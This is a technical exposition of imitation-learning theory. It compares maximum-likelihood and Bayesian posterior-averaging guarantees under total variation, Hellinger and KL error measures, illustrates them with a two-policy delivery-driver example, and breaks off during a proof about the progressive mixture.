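# Maximum likelihood versus Bayesian posterior averaging for learning a policy from demonstrations: guarantees and assumptions

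## What is being learned, and what does a guarantee say?

Imitation learning means learning how to act from recordings of an expert. The learner sees which situations the expert faced and what the expert did in each, and must produce a rule for acting the same way. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars since the late 1980s, and later to helicopters, robots and game-playing programs. It is attractive because demonstrating the desired behaviour is often easy when designing a numerical reward for it is hard (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). The first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text, is mathematically a case of imitation learning.

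There are two classical ways to turn recordings into a rule. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate rule that makes the recordings most probable. Bayesian posterior averaging averages all the candidates, giving more weight to those that predicted the recordings well. With plenty of data and a candidate that matches the expert exactly, the two methods usually give similar results. They can differ when recordings are few or no candidate matches the expert, and the theorems about them differ considerably in their assumptions and error measures.

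### The setting

Suppose a delivery driver passes two junctions on every trip and turns left or right at each. A *state* is what the driver faces at a junction, such as the traffic, and an *action* is the turn. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of actions in one episode, which here is a trip with two actions. A *trajectory* $o = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ is the record of one episode, and the learner has $n$ independent trajectories. The *expert policy* $\pi^\star$ is the policy that produced them. The task is to reproduce this policy, including any bad habits the driver has.

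The *policy class* $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner considers. Suppose it has two members. Policy A turns left with probability 0.8 at every junction, whatever the traffic, and policy B does so with probability 0.5. Real classes are much larger, such as all settings of a neural network's weights, but two policies are enough to illustrate every definition below.

For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and $H$ is the length of the passage. Appending the chosen token to the current state gives the next state. On the road, the next state also depends on things outside the driver's control, and the learner does not know their probabilities.

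The data also contain no reward, meaning no score for what people may care about, such as fuel use, punctuality or the quality of an essay. The learner can therefore only aim to match the expert's behaviour closely enough that *any* reasonable score would be nearly the same for both.

### Why the unknown dynamics do not matter

A policy and the environment together determine a probability for every trajectory:

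$$P^{\pi}(o) = \Big[P_0(s_1)\,\prod_{h<H} P_h(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)\Big]\;\prod_{h \le H} \pi_h(a_h \mid s_h).$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the first state and $P_h$ the environment's transition probabilities, both unknown. That looks like an obstacle, since the learner cannot compute $P^\pi(o)$. But the unknown factors are the same for every policy, so they cancel as soon as one compares two policies on the same trajectory:

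$$P^{\pi}(o)\,\big/\,P^{\pi'}(o) \;=\; \prod_{h \le H} \Big(\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)\,\big/\,\pi'_h(a_h \mid s_h)\Big).$$

Foster and colleagues express the same fact in logarithms. The log-likelihood of the whole dataset equals the sum of the log action probabilities plus a constant that does not depend on the policy, so fitting actions one at a time is the same optimisation as fitting the distribution of entire trajectories. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use the cancellation of the transition probabilities to run a quite different estimator, built from likelihood ratios, also without knowing those probabilities.

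Imitation can be treated as density estimation, so ordinary statistical methods apply. The learner uses $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $P^{\pi^\star}$ over trajectories to find a policy $\hat\pi$ whose distribution $P^{\hat\pi}$ is close to $P^{\pi^\star}$.

### The two learners in formulas

Maximum likelihood outputs

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \ell(\pi), \qquad \text{where}\quad \ell(\pi) = \sum_{i \le n}\,\sum_{h \le H} \log \pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i).$$

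The negative log probability of an action is called the *log loss*, so maximum likelihood is also empirical risk minimisation (ERM) under log loss. In imitation learning it is behaviour cloning with the log loss, and for text it is next-token training.

The posterior gives each policy the weight

$$w(\pi) = \frac{q(\pi)\,\prod_{i}\prod_{h} \pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}{\sum_{\pi' \in \Pi} q(\pi')\,\prod_{i}\prod_{h} \pi'_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)},$$

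where $q$ is the prior, a set of weights that the learner fixes before seeing data. The transition probabilities have cancelled here as well. Since the likelihood is the exponential of minus the total log loss, the learning-theory literature calls the same thing an exponential-weights predictor. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, treat a slightly wider family in which a learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the loss in the exponent. Standard Bayes is $\eta = 1$. For a finite class whose members all have positive prior weight, letting $\eta$ grow piles all the weight on the likeliest policy, so maximum likelihood sits at the far end of the same dial.

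Suppose the driver's two recorded trips were left-left and left-right. The probability of these four turns is $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$ under policy A and $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ under policy B, so maximum likelihood selects A. With equal prior weights, the posterior probabilities are 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B.

There is more than one way to act on those weights. A *per-step average* mixes the action probabilities at every junction, so it turns left with probability $0.62 \times 0.8 + 0.38 \times 0.5 \approx 0.69$ each time. A *per-episode average* mixes whole trajectory distributions, which amounts to drawing A or B once at the start of the trip and following it throughout. Both turn left equally often at the first junction, but the per-step average turns left twice on 47% of trips and the per-episode average on 49%. The per-episode figure is higher because a first left turn makes it more likely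 that the draw was A, which turns left more often. The gap is small here but can widen over a long horizon, and a theorem about one average does not automatically apply to the other.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, analyse a per-step average in which each step's weights depend only on the actions recorded at that step. In the example, A gets weight 0.72 at the first junction (two lefts) and 0.39 at the second (one left, one right). This suits a class in which each step may have its own rule, so that the driver could follow A at the first junction and B at the second. With $|\Pi_0|$ rules to choose from at each step, such a class has $|\Pi_0|^H$ members, compared with $|\Pi_0|$ if all steps share one rule. Guarantees usually contain $\log|\Pi|$, so allowing a different rule at each step can by itself introduce a factor of $H$ into a bound.

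### Three ways to measure the error

Let $p$ and $q$ now stand for the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ assign to an outcome (for continuous outcomes, densities, with integrals in place of sums). The literature on these learners uses three measures of the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum |p - q|, \qquad \mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q) = \sum \big(\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\big)^2, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum p \log\frac{p}{q}.$$

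Total variation (TV) has the most direct meaning. The distance $\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi^\star}, P^{\hat\pi})$ equals the largest amount by which the learner's expected score can fall short of the expert's, over all scores that depend on the trajectory and lie between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues state this for rewards that add up over steps, in settings where the state records the full history, as it does for text. Xu and colleagues write the same identity for scores between −1 and 1, but the right-hand side should then be twice as large. Correcting this doubles the bound on lost reward that they derive from it and changes nothing else.

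Squared Hellinger distance is less intuitive but is convenient in proofs, because the expected square root of a likelihood ratio, which arises naturally in analyses of maximum likelihood, is exactly $1 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{Hel}^2$. The squared distance ranges from 0 to 2. Some papers include a factor of ½ in the definition, so constants from different papers may not be directly comparable.

KL divergence is what log loss measures. The expected log loss of a policy on a fresh expert trajectory, minus the expert's own, equals $\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\pi})$. It has no upper limit. It also splits exactly into steps. Let $k_h(s)$ be the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the policy's in state $s$ at step $h$. The chain rule then gives, on average over the expert's trajectories,

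$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\big[k_1(s_1) + k_2(s_2) + \dots + k_H(s_H)\big].$$

This sum runs over the states that the expert visits, which are the states in the recordings. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi}\|P^{\pi^\star})$, where the sum runs over the states that the learner's policy reaches. Recordings of the expert alone do not show what the expert would do in those states.

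For policies A and B the three measures come out as follows, with A in the role of $P$:

| | one junction | a trip of 2 | a trip of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.103 | 0.200 | 1.86 |
| KL | 0.193 | 0.385 | 9.64 |

The 0.39 is the difference between the average scores under A and B, 0.64 and 0.25, when two left turns score 1 and anything else scores 0. Over fifty junctions, TV and squared Hellinger are close to their maximum values, because one trip of that length is enough to tell the two drivers apart. KL keeps growing in proportion to the length of the trip.

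Four inequalities connect the measures, and most of the theory moves between them.

- $\mathrm{TV} \le \mathrm{Hel}$. Write $|p-q|$ as $|\sqrt p - \sqrt q|\,(\sqrt p + \sqrt q)$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the other direction, $\mathrm{Hel}^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$.
- $\mathrm{Hel}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, gets this from $(\sqrt{x}-1)^2 \le x - 1 - \log x$ with $x = q/p$, averaged over $P$.
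- $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is Pinsker's inequality. It beats chaining the previous two by a factor of $\sqrt2$.
- $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \le (2 + \log V)\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q)$ whenever $p/q \le V$ everywhere.

The last one needs its condition. Suppose the expert turns right once in a hundred times and some candidate never does. Squared Hellinger distance at that junction is about 0.01, but KL is infinite. Kaji shows that KL is at most $3\,\mathrm{Hel}^2$ plus the part of the average of $\log(p/q)$ that comes from outcomes more than four times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. (Any fixed number above one would do in place of four.) So KL can be much larger than squared Hellinger distance only when the expert takes actions that the candidate nearly rules out.

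Chen, Suh and Goldsmith (2015), in *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements*, give a short proof of the fourth inequality. With $x = p/q$, the averages of $x\log x - x + 1$ and $(\sqrt x - 1)^2$ under $Q$ are KL and squared Hellinger, respectively. They show that the first function is at most $(2 + |\log x|)$ times the second. They assume that $p/q$ is bounded both above and below, but an upper bound is enough, since the factor 2 suffices without the logarithm when $x \le 1$. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) credits the inequality to a 1998 lemma of Yang and Barron.

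In imitation learning, papers usually impose the condition at each step. Xu and colleagues assume a *log-ratio bound* $G$, meaning that $\log\big(\pi^\star_h(a\mid s)/\pi_h(a\mid s)\big) \le G$ for every policy in $\Pi$, every step, every state and every action. Rohatgi and colleagues write the same assumption as a limit $W = e^G$ on the ratio itself. Any mixture of policies in $\Pi$ then satisfies the bound too. But ratios multiply along a trajectory, so $V$ can be as large as $W^H$, and the factor for converting squared Hellinger to KL over whole trajectories is $2 + HG$. For a long text this factor is large even when $G$ is modest, which suggests that results in the two measures may differ.

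### The form of a guarantee

Most results about either learner fit one template. For some measure $d$,

$$d(P^{\pi^\star}, P^{\hat\pi}) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} d(P^{\pi^\star}, P^{\pi}) \;+\; \mathrm{est}(n).$$

The minimum is the error of the best policy in the class, and the *approximation factor* $C$ multiplies it. The *estimation error* $\mathrm{est}(n)$ shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, typically like $\log|\Pi|/n$ times factors that may include $H$ and $G$. For example, if $C = 2$, the best policy in the class has error 0.05, and the estimation error is $10/n$, then a thousand trajectories give a bound of 0.11, and no amount of further data brings it below 0.10. A large $C$ is therefore more worrying than a large estimation error, which more data can reduce.

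The two sides of the bound can use different measures. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a maximum-likelihood guarantee with squared Hellinger distance on the left and four times a KL divergence on the right. Because squared Hellinger distance is never larger than KL divergence, such a bound is easier to obtain than one with the same constants that uses either measure on both sides. Two theorems with the same $C$ can therefore differ greatly in strength.

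The rest of the template also varies from paper to paper, beginning with whether the expert's policy is in $\Pi$. The first term vanishes if it is (the *well-specified* case), leaving only estimation error, but remains if it is not (the *misspecified* case). Rohatgi and colleagues list ordinary causes of misspecification: the expert reacts to the whole history while the learner's policies depend only on the current state, or a small model has to copy a larger one.

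The guarantee also depends on what the learner may output. A *proper* learner must return a member of $\Pi$, so its error can never be below the minimum in the template. An *improper* learner can go below that minimum because it may return something else, such as a mixture. For example, if the driver actually turns left 65% of the time, the KL error per junction is 0.061 for policy A, 0.046 for policy B, and 0.003 for the per-step average from above, which turns left 69% of the time. Maximum likelihood is proper and posterior averaging generally is not, so a lower bound for proper learners may not apply to the posterior average.

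A guarantee can hold *in expectation*, averaged over the random draw of recordings, or *with high probability*, meaning for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible draws. A high-probability guarantee is more useful to someone who has just one dataset. Markov's inequality converts an expectation bound into a high-probability bound but multiplies it by $1/\delta$, whereas a direct proof often adds only a $\log(1/\delta)$ term to the estimation error. At $\delta = 0.01$, $1/\delta$ is 100 and $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6.

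The symbol $\log|\Pi|$ makes sense only for a finite class. Neural networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so proofs replace $|\Pi|$ with the size of a finite subset that closely approximates every member. This loosens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how close the approximation is.

Finally, an error can be measured per step or per trajectory. By the chain rule, an average KL of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a passage of 500 tokens. At that size, Pinsker's inequality gives no information about total variation, because its bound exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take. A per-step bound that does not mention the horizon $H$ can therefore correspond to a trajectory error $H$ times as large. The constants in a trajectory-level bound can also depend on $H$. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* warns that the likelihood-ratio constants in its guarantees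 may grow with $H$, even though $H$ does not appear explicitly. Bounds on KL or squared Hellinger distance become bounds on lost reward only after taking a square root, so an error of order $1/n$ in either measure gives a reward bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ unless a separate argument improves the conversion.

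## How close does maximum likelihood get when the expert is in the policy class?

Let $\Pi$ be finite, and suppose that it contains the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a thousand policies, ten thousand trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0020. Total variation is at most the square root of this, so the probability of any event differs by at most 4.5 percentage points between the two trajectory distributions.

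The bound allows any environment, a stochastic expert, and policies that give some actions probability zero. The horizon $H$ does not appear on the right-hand side, even though the distance on the left compares whole trajectories.

### The proof

A policy far from the expert's very rarely assigns the expert's data as high a likelihood as the expert's policy does. The maximum-likelihood policy always assigns at least as high a likelihood, so it is unlikely to be far from the expert's.

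**Step 1: the expected square root.** Fix a policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and compare its likelihood with the expert's on the $n$ trajectories:

$$R_n(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P^{\pi}(o^i)}{P^{\pi^\star}(o^i)}.$$

The expected value of $R_n(\pi)$ is no help, because it can equal 1 for near and far policies alike. The square root is more informative. For a single trajectory drawn from the expert,

$$\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{P^{\pi}(o)}{P^{\pi^\star}(o)}} = \sum_o \sqrt{P^{\pi}(o)\,P^{\pi^\star}(o)} = 1 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}).$$

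The trajectories are independent, so the expectations multiply. Since $1 - x \le e^{-x}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\sqrt{R_n(\pi)} = \Big(1 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\Big)^n \le \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\Big).$$

**Step 2: Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random variable is at least 1 with probability at most its mean. So $\pi$ has at least as high a likelihood as the expert, meaning $R_n(\pi) \ge 1$, with probability at most $\exp(-\tfrac{n}{2}\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star}))$.

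**Step 3 (union bound).** Call $\pi$ *far* if its squared Hellinger distance from the expert exceeds $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. By step 2, the likelihood of each far policy matches or exceeds the expert's with probability below $\delta/|\Pi|$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ far policies, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ this happens for none of them.

**Step 4.** The policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the likelihood over a class that contains $\pi^\star$, so $R_n(\hat\pi) \ge 1$ on every dataset. Hence $\hat\pi$ is not far, which proves the claim.

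Only step 4 uses the assumption that the expert is in the class. Zero probabilities cause no problem, because a policy that assigns probability zero to a recorded action has $R_n = 0$, so maximum likelihood does not select it.

In the earlier example of two delivery drivers, suppose A is the expert and each trip has two junctions. The expected square root of the likelihood ratio of B to A is exactly 0.9 per trip, so the probability that B's likelihood matches or exceeds A's after $n$ trips is at most $0.9^n$. At 29 trips this bound is 4.7%, while the true probability is about 0.7%. Markov's inequality is therefore loose here, but the bound falls geometrically, so more trips make up the difference.

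Training in practice usually stops somewhat short of the maximum. Applying Markov's inequality to $\sqrt{R_n(\pi)}$ with the threshold chosen separately for each policy gives a version for all of them at once: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac1n \log\frac{1}{R_n(\pi)}.$$

If the optimiser stops at a policy whose log-likelihood is within $\varepsilon n$ of the best, the guarantee worsens by only $\varepsilon$.

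The direct proof shows that the factor 2 is correct. Foster and colleagues present the theorem as a special case of a more general one, but the general theorem gives only the weaker bound $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, or 0.0064 for the numbers above. Its constant is larger because it needs extra steps to cover infinite classes and experts outside the class.

The $1/n$ rate is the best possible. If two policies are at squared distance $1/(2n)$, any method of choosing between them from $n$ trajectories errs about one time in six or more for at least one of the two possible experts.

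### Where the argument comes from

The proof is much older than its use in imitation learning. Wong and Shen (1995), in *Probability Inequalities for Likelihood Ratios and Convergence Rates of Sieve MLES*, treated the harder case of infinite classes. They showed that even the largest likelihood ratio among all densities at Hellinger distance at least $\varepsilon$ from the truth is exponentially small in $n\varepsilon^2$. Their only condition is that $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the class.

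Sara van de Geer's book *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* (2000), another standard reference, also gives methods for controlling how much the fitted model can overfit. *Refined Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Finite Mixture Models* (2022) borrows from one of van de Geer's proofs the result that, with high probability, the maximised log-likelihood exceeds that of the truth by at most a multiple of $\log n$. For a finite class, each $R_n(\pi)$ has mean at most 1, so Markov's inequality and a union bound show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best log-likelihood exceeds the expert's by at most $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$.

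Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, gives finite-sample bounds and credits an earlier version to Andrew Barron and Jonathan Li. When the truth is one of $N$ candidates, Zhang's inequality for maximum likelihood becomes $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Hel}^2 \le 2\log N/n$ in the notation used here. (The published formula has $\log(1/N)$ where it should have $\log N$.) This bound holds in expectation, whereas the theorem above holds with high probability.

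Another of Zhang's bounds shows when $\log|\Pi|$ is too pessimistic. For maximum likelihood over a finite class that contains the expert, it implies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac4n \log \sum_{\pi\in\Pi} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac n4\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\Big).$$

The expert contributes 1 to the sum, and a distant policy contributes almost nothing. For example, a class of a thousand policies might have the other 999 all at squared distance 0.02 or more from the expert. With ten thousand trajectories, each of those then contributes at most $e^{-50}$, and the bound is practically zero. So a larger class loosens the bound mainly when it adds policies close enough to the expert to be confused with it.

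Foster and colleagues applied the theorem to imitation by treating each whole trajectory as one draw. The actions within an episode depend on each other, but the proof only requires the episodes to be independent. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) states the one-step version: if a class $\mathcal P$ of conditional distributions contains the true one, then the squared Hellinger distance, averaged over inputs, is at most $2\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)/n$. This version is useful below for classes that have a separate rule at each step.

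### Where the horizon hides

Longer episodes do not make the bound worse, because the small differences at each step that add up over a trajectory also make the wrong policy easier to detect. With two junctions per trip, the bound $0.9^n$ needs 29 trips to fall below 5%. With fifty junctions per trip, the expected square root is $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$, and two trips are enough. The two policies are much further apart on the longer trips, but the learner is much less likely to choose the wrong one.

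The guarantee can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $\log|\Pi|$. This term is $H$ times as large when each step has its own rule from $\Pi_0$ as it is when all steps share one rule.

For the class of all deterministic policies in an environment with 50 states and 4 actions, Foster and colleagues count $\log|\Pi|$ as $50\log 4 \approx 69$ if the rule is the same at every step, and $H$ times as much if it may change between steps. With $H = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on squared Hellinger distance is 0.014 for the shared rule and 1.39 for separate rules. The second bound is almost useless, since squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. With separate rules, each recorded action gives information about only one of the hundred rules, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many trajectories to get the same bound.

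Neural networks for text usually share their weights across positions, so they are closer to the shared case. For policies with $d$ shared parameters, where the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of known features, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors. Rohatgi and colleagues show that gradient ascent reaches this rate in polynomial time for text models of this form. The log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, so it has no poor local maxima. For infinite classes such as this one, the bound can again depend on $H$, but only inside the logarithm, because longer episodes require a finer approximation of the class in the proof.

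The horizon $H$ also matters when the goal is to copy a different policy from the one that produced the data, because the theorem only covers the policy that produced the data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who slips with probability $\eta$ at each step and then draws the action from a noise distribution. Even if the learner knows $\eta$ and the noise distribution, maximum likelihood only guarantees that the learned policy with slips added is close to the expert with slips. Once $\eta$ is larger than roughly $1/H$, the learner may need a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with $H$ to match the expert without slips from recordings alone. One reason is that recordings without slips become rare. At a 5% slip rate, only 0.6% of trajectories with a hundred actions contain no slip.

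### Why the same learner has no such guarantee in KL

Without a further assumption, there is no bound on the KL divergence between the expert and the maximum likelihood policy, even though maximum likelihood minimises log loss and the expected excess log loss is a KL divergence. A counterexample needs only two policies in the class.

Suppose $\Pi$ contains the policy of the earlier expert, who turns right at 1% of junctions, and a policy that always turns left. If the recordings contain no right turns, the always-left policy gives them probability 1 and the expert's policy gives them less, so maximum likelihood picks the always-left policy. With two junctions per trip, this happens with probability $0.99^{2n}$, which is 13% for $n = 100$ trips. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the learned policy gives probability 0 to right turns, which the expert makes on one trip in fifty. The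 squared Hellinger distance, however, is 0.02, well below the theorem's limit of 0.074 for $\delta = 0.05$.

The probability of this accident falls with more data, dropping below 5% at 150 trips, but it never reaches zero, so the *expected* KL divergence is infinite for every $n$. A high-probability bound that covers all experts also fails, because however large $n$ is, an expert who turns right with probability $1/(2n)$ at each junction leaves no right turn in the recordings about 37% of the time. Zhang gives the same reason for working with Hellinger-type distances, which is that the KL risk can be infinite with positive probability at any sample size.

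In some infinite classes, the failure is routine. *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) considers densities whose logarithm is concave, such as the normal distribution. The maximum-likelihood density in this class is zero outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every observation. A normal distribution has some probability outside that region, so the KL divergence from the normal distribution to the maximum-likelihood density is infinite on every dataset. The squared Hellinger distance between them still shrinks at a known rate as the dataset grows.

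The difference arises because the proof above averages the square root of a likelihood ratio, to which a ratio of zero contributes only zero, while KL averages a logarithm, which is unbounded near zero. Foster and colleagues observe that the KL bounds for behaviour cloning in Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) require a lower limit on action probabilities and grow linearly with $H$. Foster and colleagues expect both limitations to be inherent to KL.

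### The repair under a log-ratio bound

Suppose now that the log-ratio bound $G = \log W$ holds, so that no policy in $\Pi$ nearly rules out an action of the expert's. Converting the theorem to KL over whole trajectories then costs the factor $2 + HG$ from the previous section:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\hat\pi}) \;\le\; (2 + HG)\,\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any finite class that contains the expert.

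With $|\Pi| = 1000$, $H = 100$, $W = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the Hellinger factor is 0.00198 as before and $2 + HG$ is about 232, so the KL bound is 0.46. Reducing it to 0.002 would take about 2.3 million trajectories. The Hellinger bound is also much tighter for total variation here, giving 0.045, compared with 0.48 from applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL bound.

The choice of conversion matters at this horizon. *Convergence Rates for Mixture-of-Experts* (2011) uses the factor $2(1 + \log V)$, where $V$ is the limit on the likelihood ratio, here $W^H$. This would raise the bound to 0.92. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) uses a factor equivalent to about $2.38\max\{1, \log V\}$ for the squared Hellinger distance as defined here, which would raise the bound to 1.08. This factor is the smallest of the three for some values of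 $V$ close to 1, but $V$ is much larger for long trajectories.

When each step has its own rule, the general formula is poor, because $H$ enters twice: once through $HG$ and once through $\log|\Pi|$. It is better to work one step at a time. Maximum likelihood then fits each rule separately, so the one-step theorem applies to each rule with failure probability $\delta/H$. Converting to KL at a single step costs only the factor $2 + G$. Adding up the steps by the chain rule gives

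$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\hat\pi}) \;\le\; H\,(2+G)\,\frac{2\log(H|\Pi_0|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This grows like $H\log H$ instead of $H^2$, the same growth that Xu and colleagues obtain by a longer argument that also covers experts outside the class. For a thousand candidate rules and otherwise the same numbers, the bounds are:

| | one shared rule | a separate rule at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
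| Squared Hellinger | 0.0020 | 0.139 |
| KL | 0.46 | 1.25 |

Sharing a rule improves the Hellinger bound by a factor of 70 and the KL bound by less than 3.

The log-ratio bound is restrictive when actions are continuous. Kaji points out that even normal distributions with different means violate it, since the ratio of their densities has no upper limit. The bound therefore excludes policies that add normally distributed noise to a steering angle, although the KL divergence between two such policies with the same noise level is finite at every step. A weaker condition is enough. Kaji proves that KL is at most a multiple of squared Hellinger distance if and only if the contribution to KL from outcomes more than four times as likely under the expert is also at most a multiple of that distance. Over long trajectories, though, the multiple may depend on $H$.

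The linear growth in $H$ is unavoidable, at least for learners that must return a policy in the class. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound of a constant times $HG^2\log|\Pi_0|/n$ when each step has its own rule, the expert is in the class, and $G$ is at most 1. The printed theorem has $|\Pi|$ in place of $|\Pi_0|$. If $\Pi$ means the whole class, the printed bound is $H$ times larger than the one they prove, and for large $H$ it would exceed their own upper bound. For rules shared across steps, their argument uses experts outside the class.

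A shared rule has the same problem when the expert is in the class, as a variant of the driver example shows. Suppose each trip is foggy throughout with probability $1/n$ and clear otherwise. The class has two policies that agree in clear weather. In fog, one turns left with probability 0.9 at each junction and the other with probability 0.1. About 37% of the time, none of the $n$ recorded trips is foggy, so they contain no information about which policy is the expert's. For at least one of the two possible experts, the learner then picks the wrong policy at least half of the time. When it does, the KL divergence is $1.76H/n$, because a foggy trip has probability $1/n$ and each of its $H$ junctions adds 1.76. The squared Hellinger distance is at most $2/n$ for every $H$, because the two policies differ only on foggy trips.

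## What does averaging over the posterior guarantee?

In the fog example, a learner that averages does not have to choose one policy for weather it has never seen. Let $w_i(\pi)$ be the posterior weight of $\pi$ after the first $i$ trajectories, starting from equal weights, and let $\hat P_i = \sum_\pi w_i(\pi)\,P^\pi$ be the per-episode average with those weights. The *progressive mixture* is the equal-weight average of the predictors formed along the way:

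$$\bar P = \frac1n \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat P_i.$$

For any finite class $\Pi$ and any expert, it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P) \;\le\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\pi}) + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The approximation factor is 1, the expert may be outside the class, and neither the log-ratio bound $G$ nor the horizon $H$ appears. (If every policy in $\Pi$ rules out something that the expert does, the minimum is infinite and the bound is empty.)

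With a thousand policies, ten thousand trajectories and the expert in the class, the right-hand side is 0.0007 for episodes of any length. Markov's inequality converts this into a bound of 0.014 with probability 95%. At the same confidence, the KL bound for maximum likelihood in the previous section was 0.46 for episodes of 100 actions, and it relied on the log-ratio bound.

The advantage is specific to KL. Pinsker's inequality converts the KL bound of 0.014 into a total variation bound of 0.083, which is worse than the 0.045 that maximum likelihood achieves at that confidence.

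No method that selects a single policy can match the KL guarantee. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* shows this with two candidate distributions over three outcomes. Both give outcome 0 probability $1-\eta$. One puts the remaining $\eta$ on outcome 1 and the other on outcome 2, with $\eta$ so small that all $n$ draws are 0 with probability 0.99. When all draws are 0, both candidates have the same likelihood, and choosing the wrong one gives infinite KL. So any deterministic selection rule has infinite KL with probability at least 99% for one of the two possible truths. On the same data, the posterior keeps half its weight on each candidate, and the KL divergence from the truth to the average is $\eta\log 2$, about $0.007/n$.

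### The proof

Let $M_i$ be the average likelihood of the first $i$ trajectories over the class, with $M_0 = 1$:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\prod_{j\le i} P^{\pi}(o^j).$$

The posterior weight $w_i(\pi)$ is the likelihood of $\pi$ divided by $|\Pi|\,M_i$. The probability that $\hat P_i$ gives to the next trajectory is therefore a ratio of successive averages, $\hat P_i(o^{i+1}) = M_{i+1}/M_i$. When one adds up the log losses, everything cancels except the last term:

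$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} -\log \hat P_i(o^{i+1}) = -\log M_n.$$

The average $M_n$ contains the likelihood of each policy with weight $1/|\Pi|$, and the other terms are not negative. Dropping them gives, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} -\log \hat P_i(o^{i+1}) \;\le\; \log|\Pi| + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P^{\pi}(o^i).$$

This inequality holds for every possible sequence of trajectories. It involves no probability yet, and the environment's unknown factors appear equally on both sides.

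The delivery driver's two recorded trips illustrate this guarantee. With equal prior weights, the average gives left-left a probability of $0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.25 = 0.445$. After that trip, the weight of policy A rises to 0.72, and the average gives left-right a probability of 0.185. The product of these two probabilities is 0.0825, which equals the mean of the two policies' likelihoods, 0.1024 and 0.0625. The average's total log loss is 2.50 and policy A's is 2.28. The difference of 0.22 is well below the limit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

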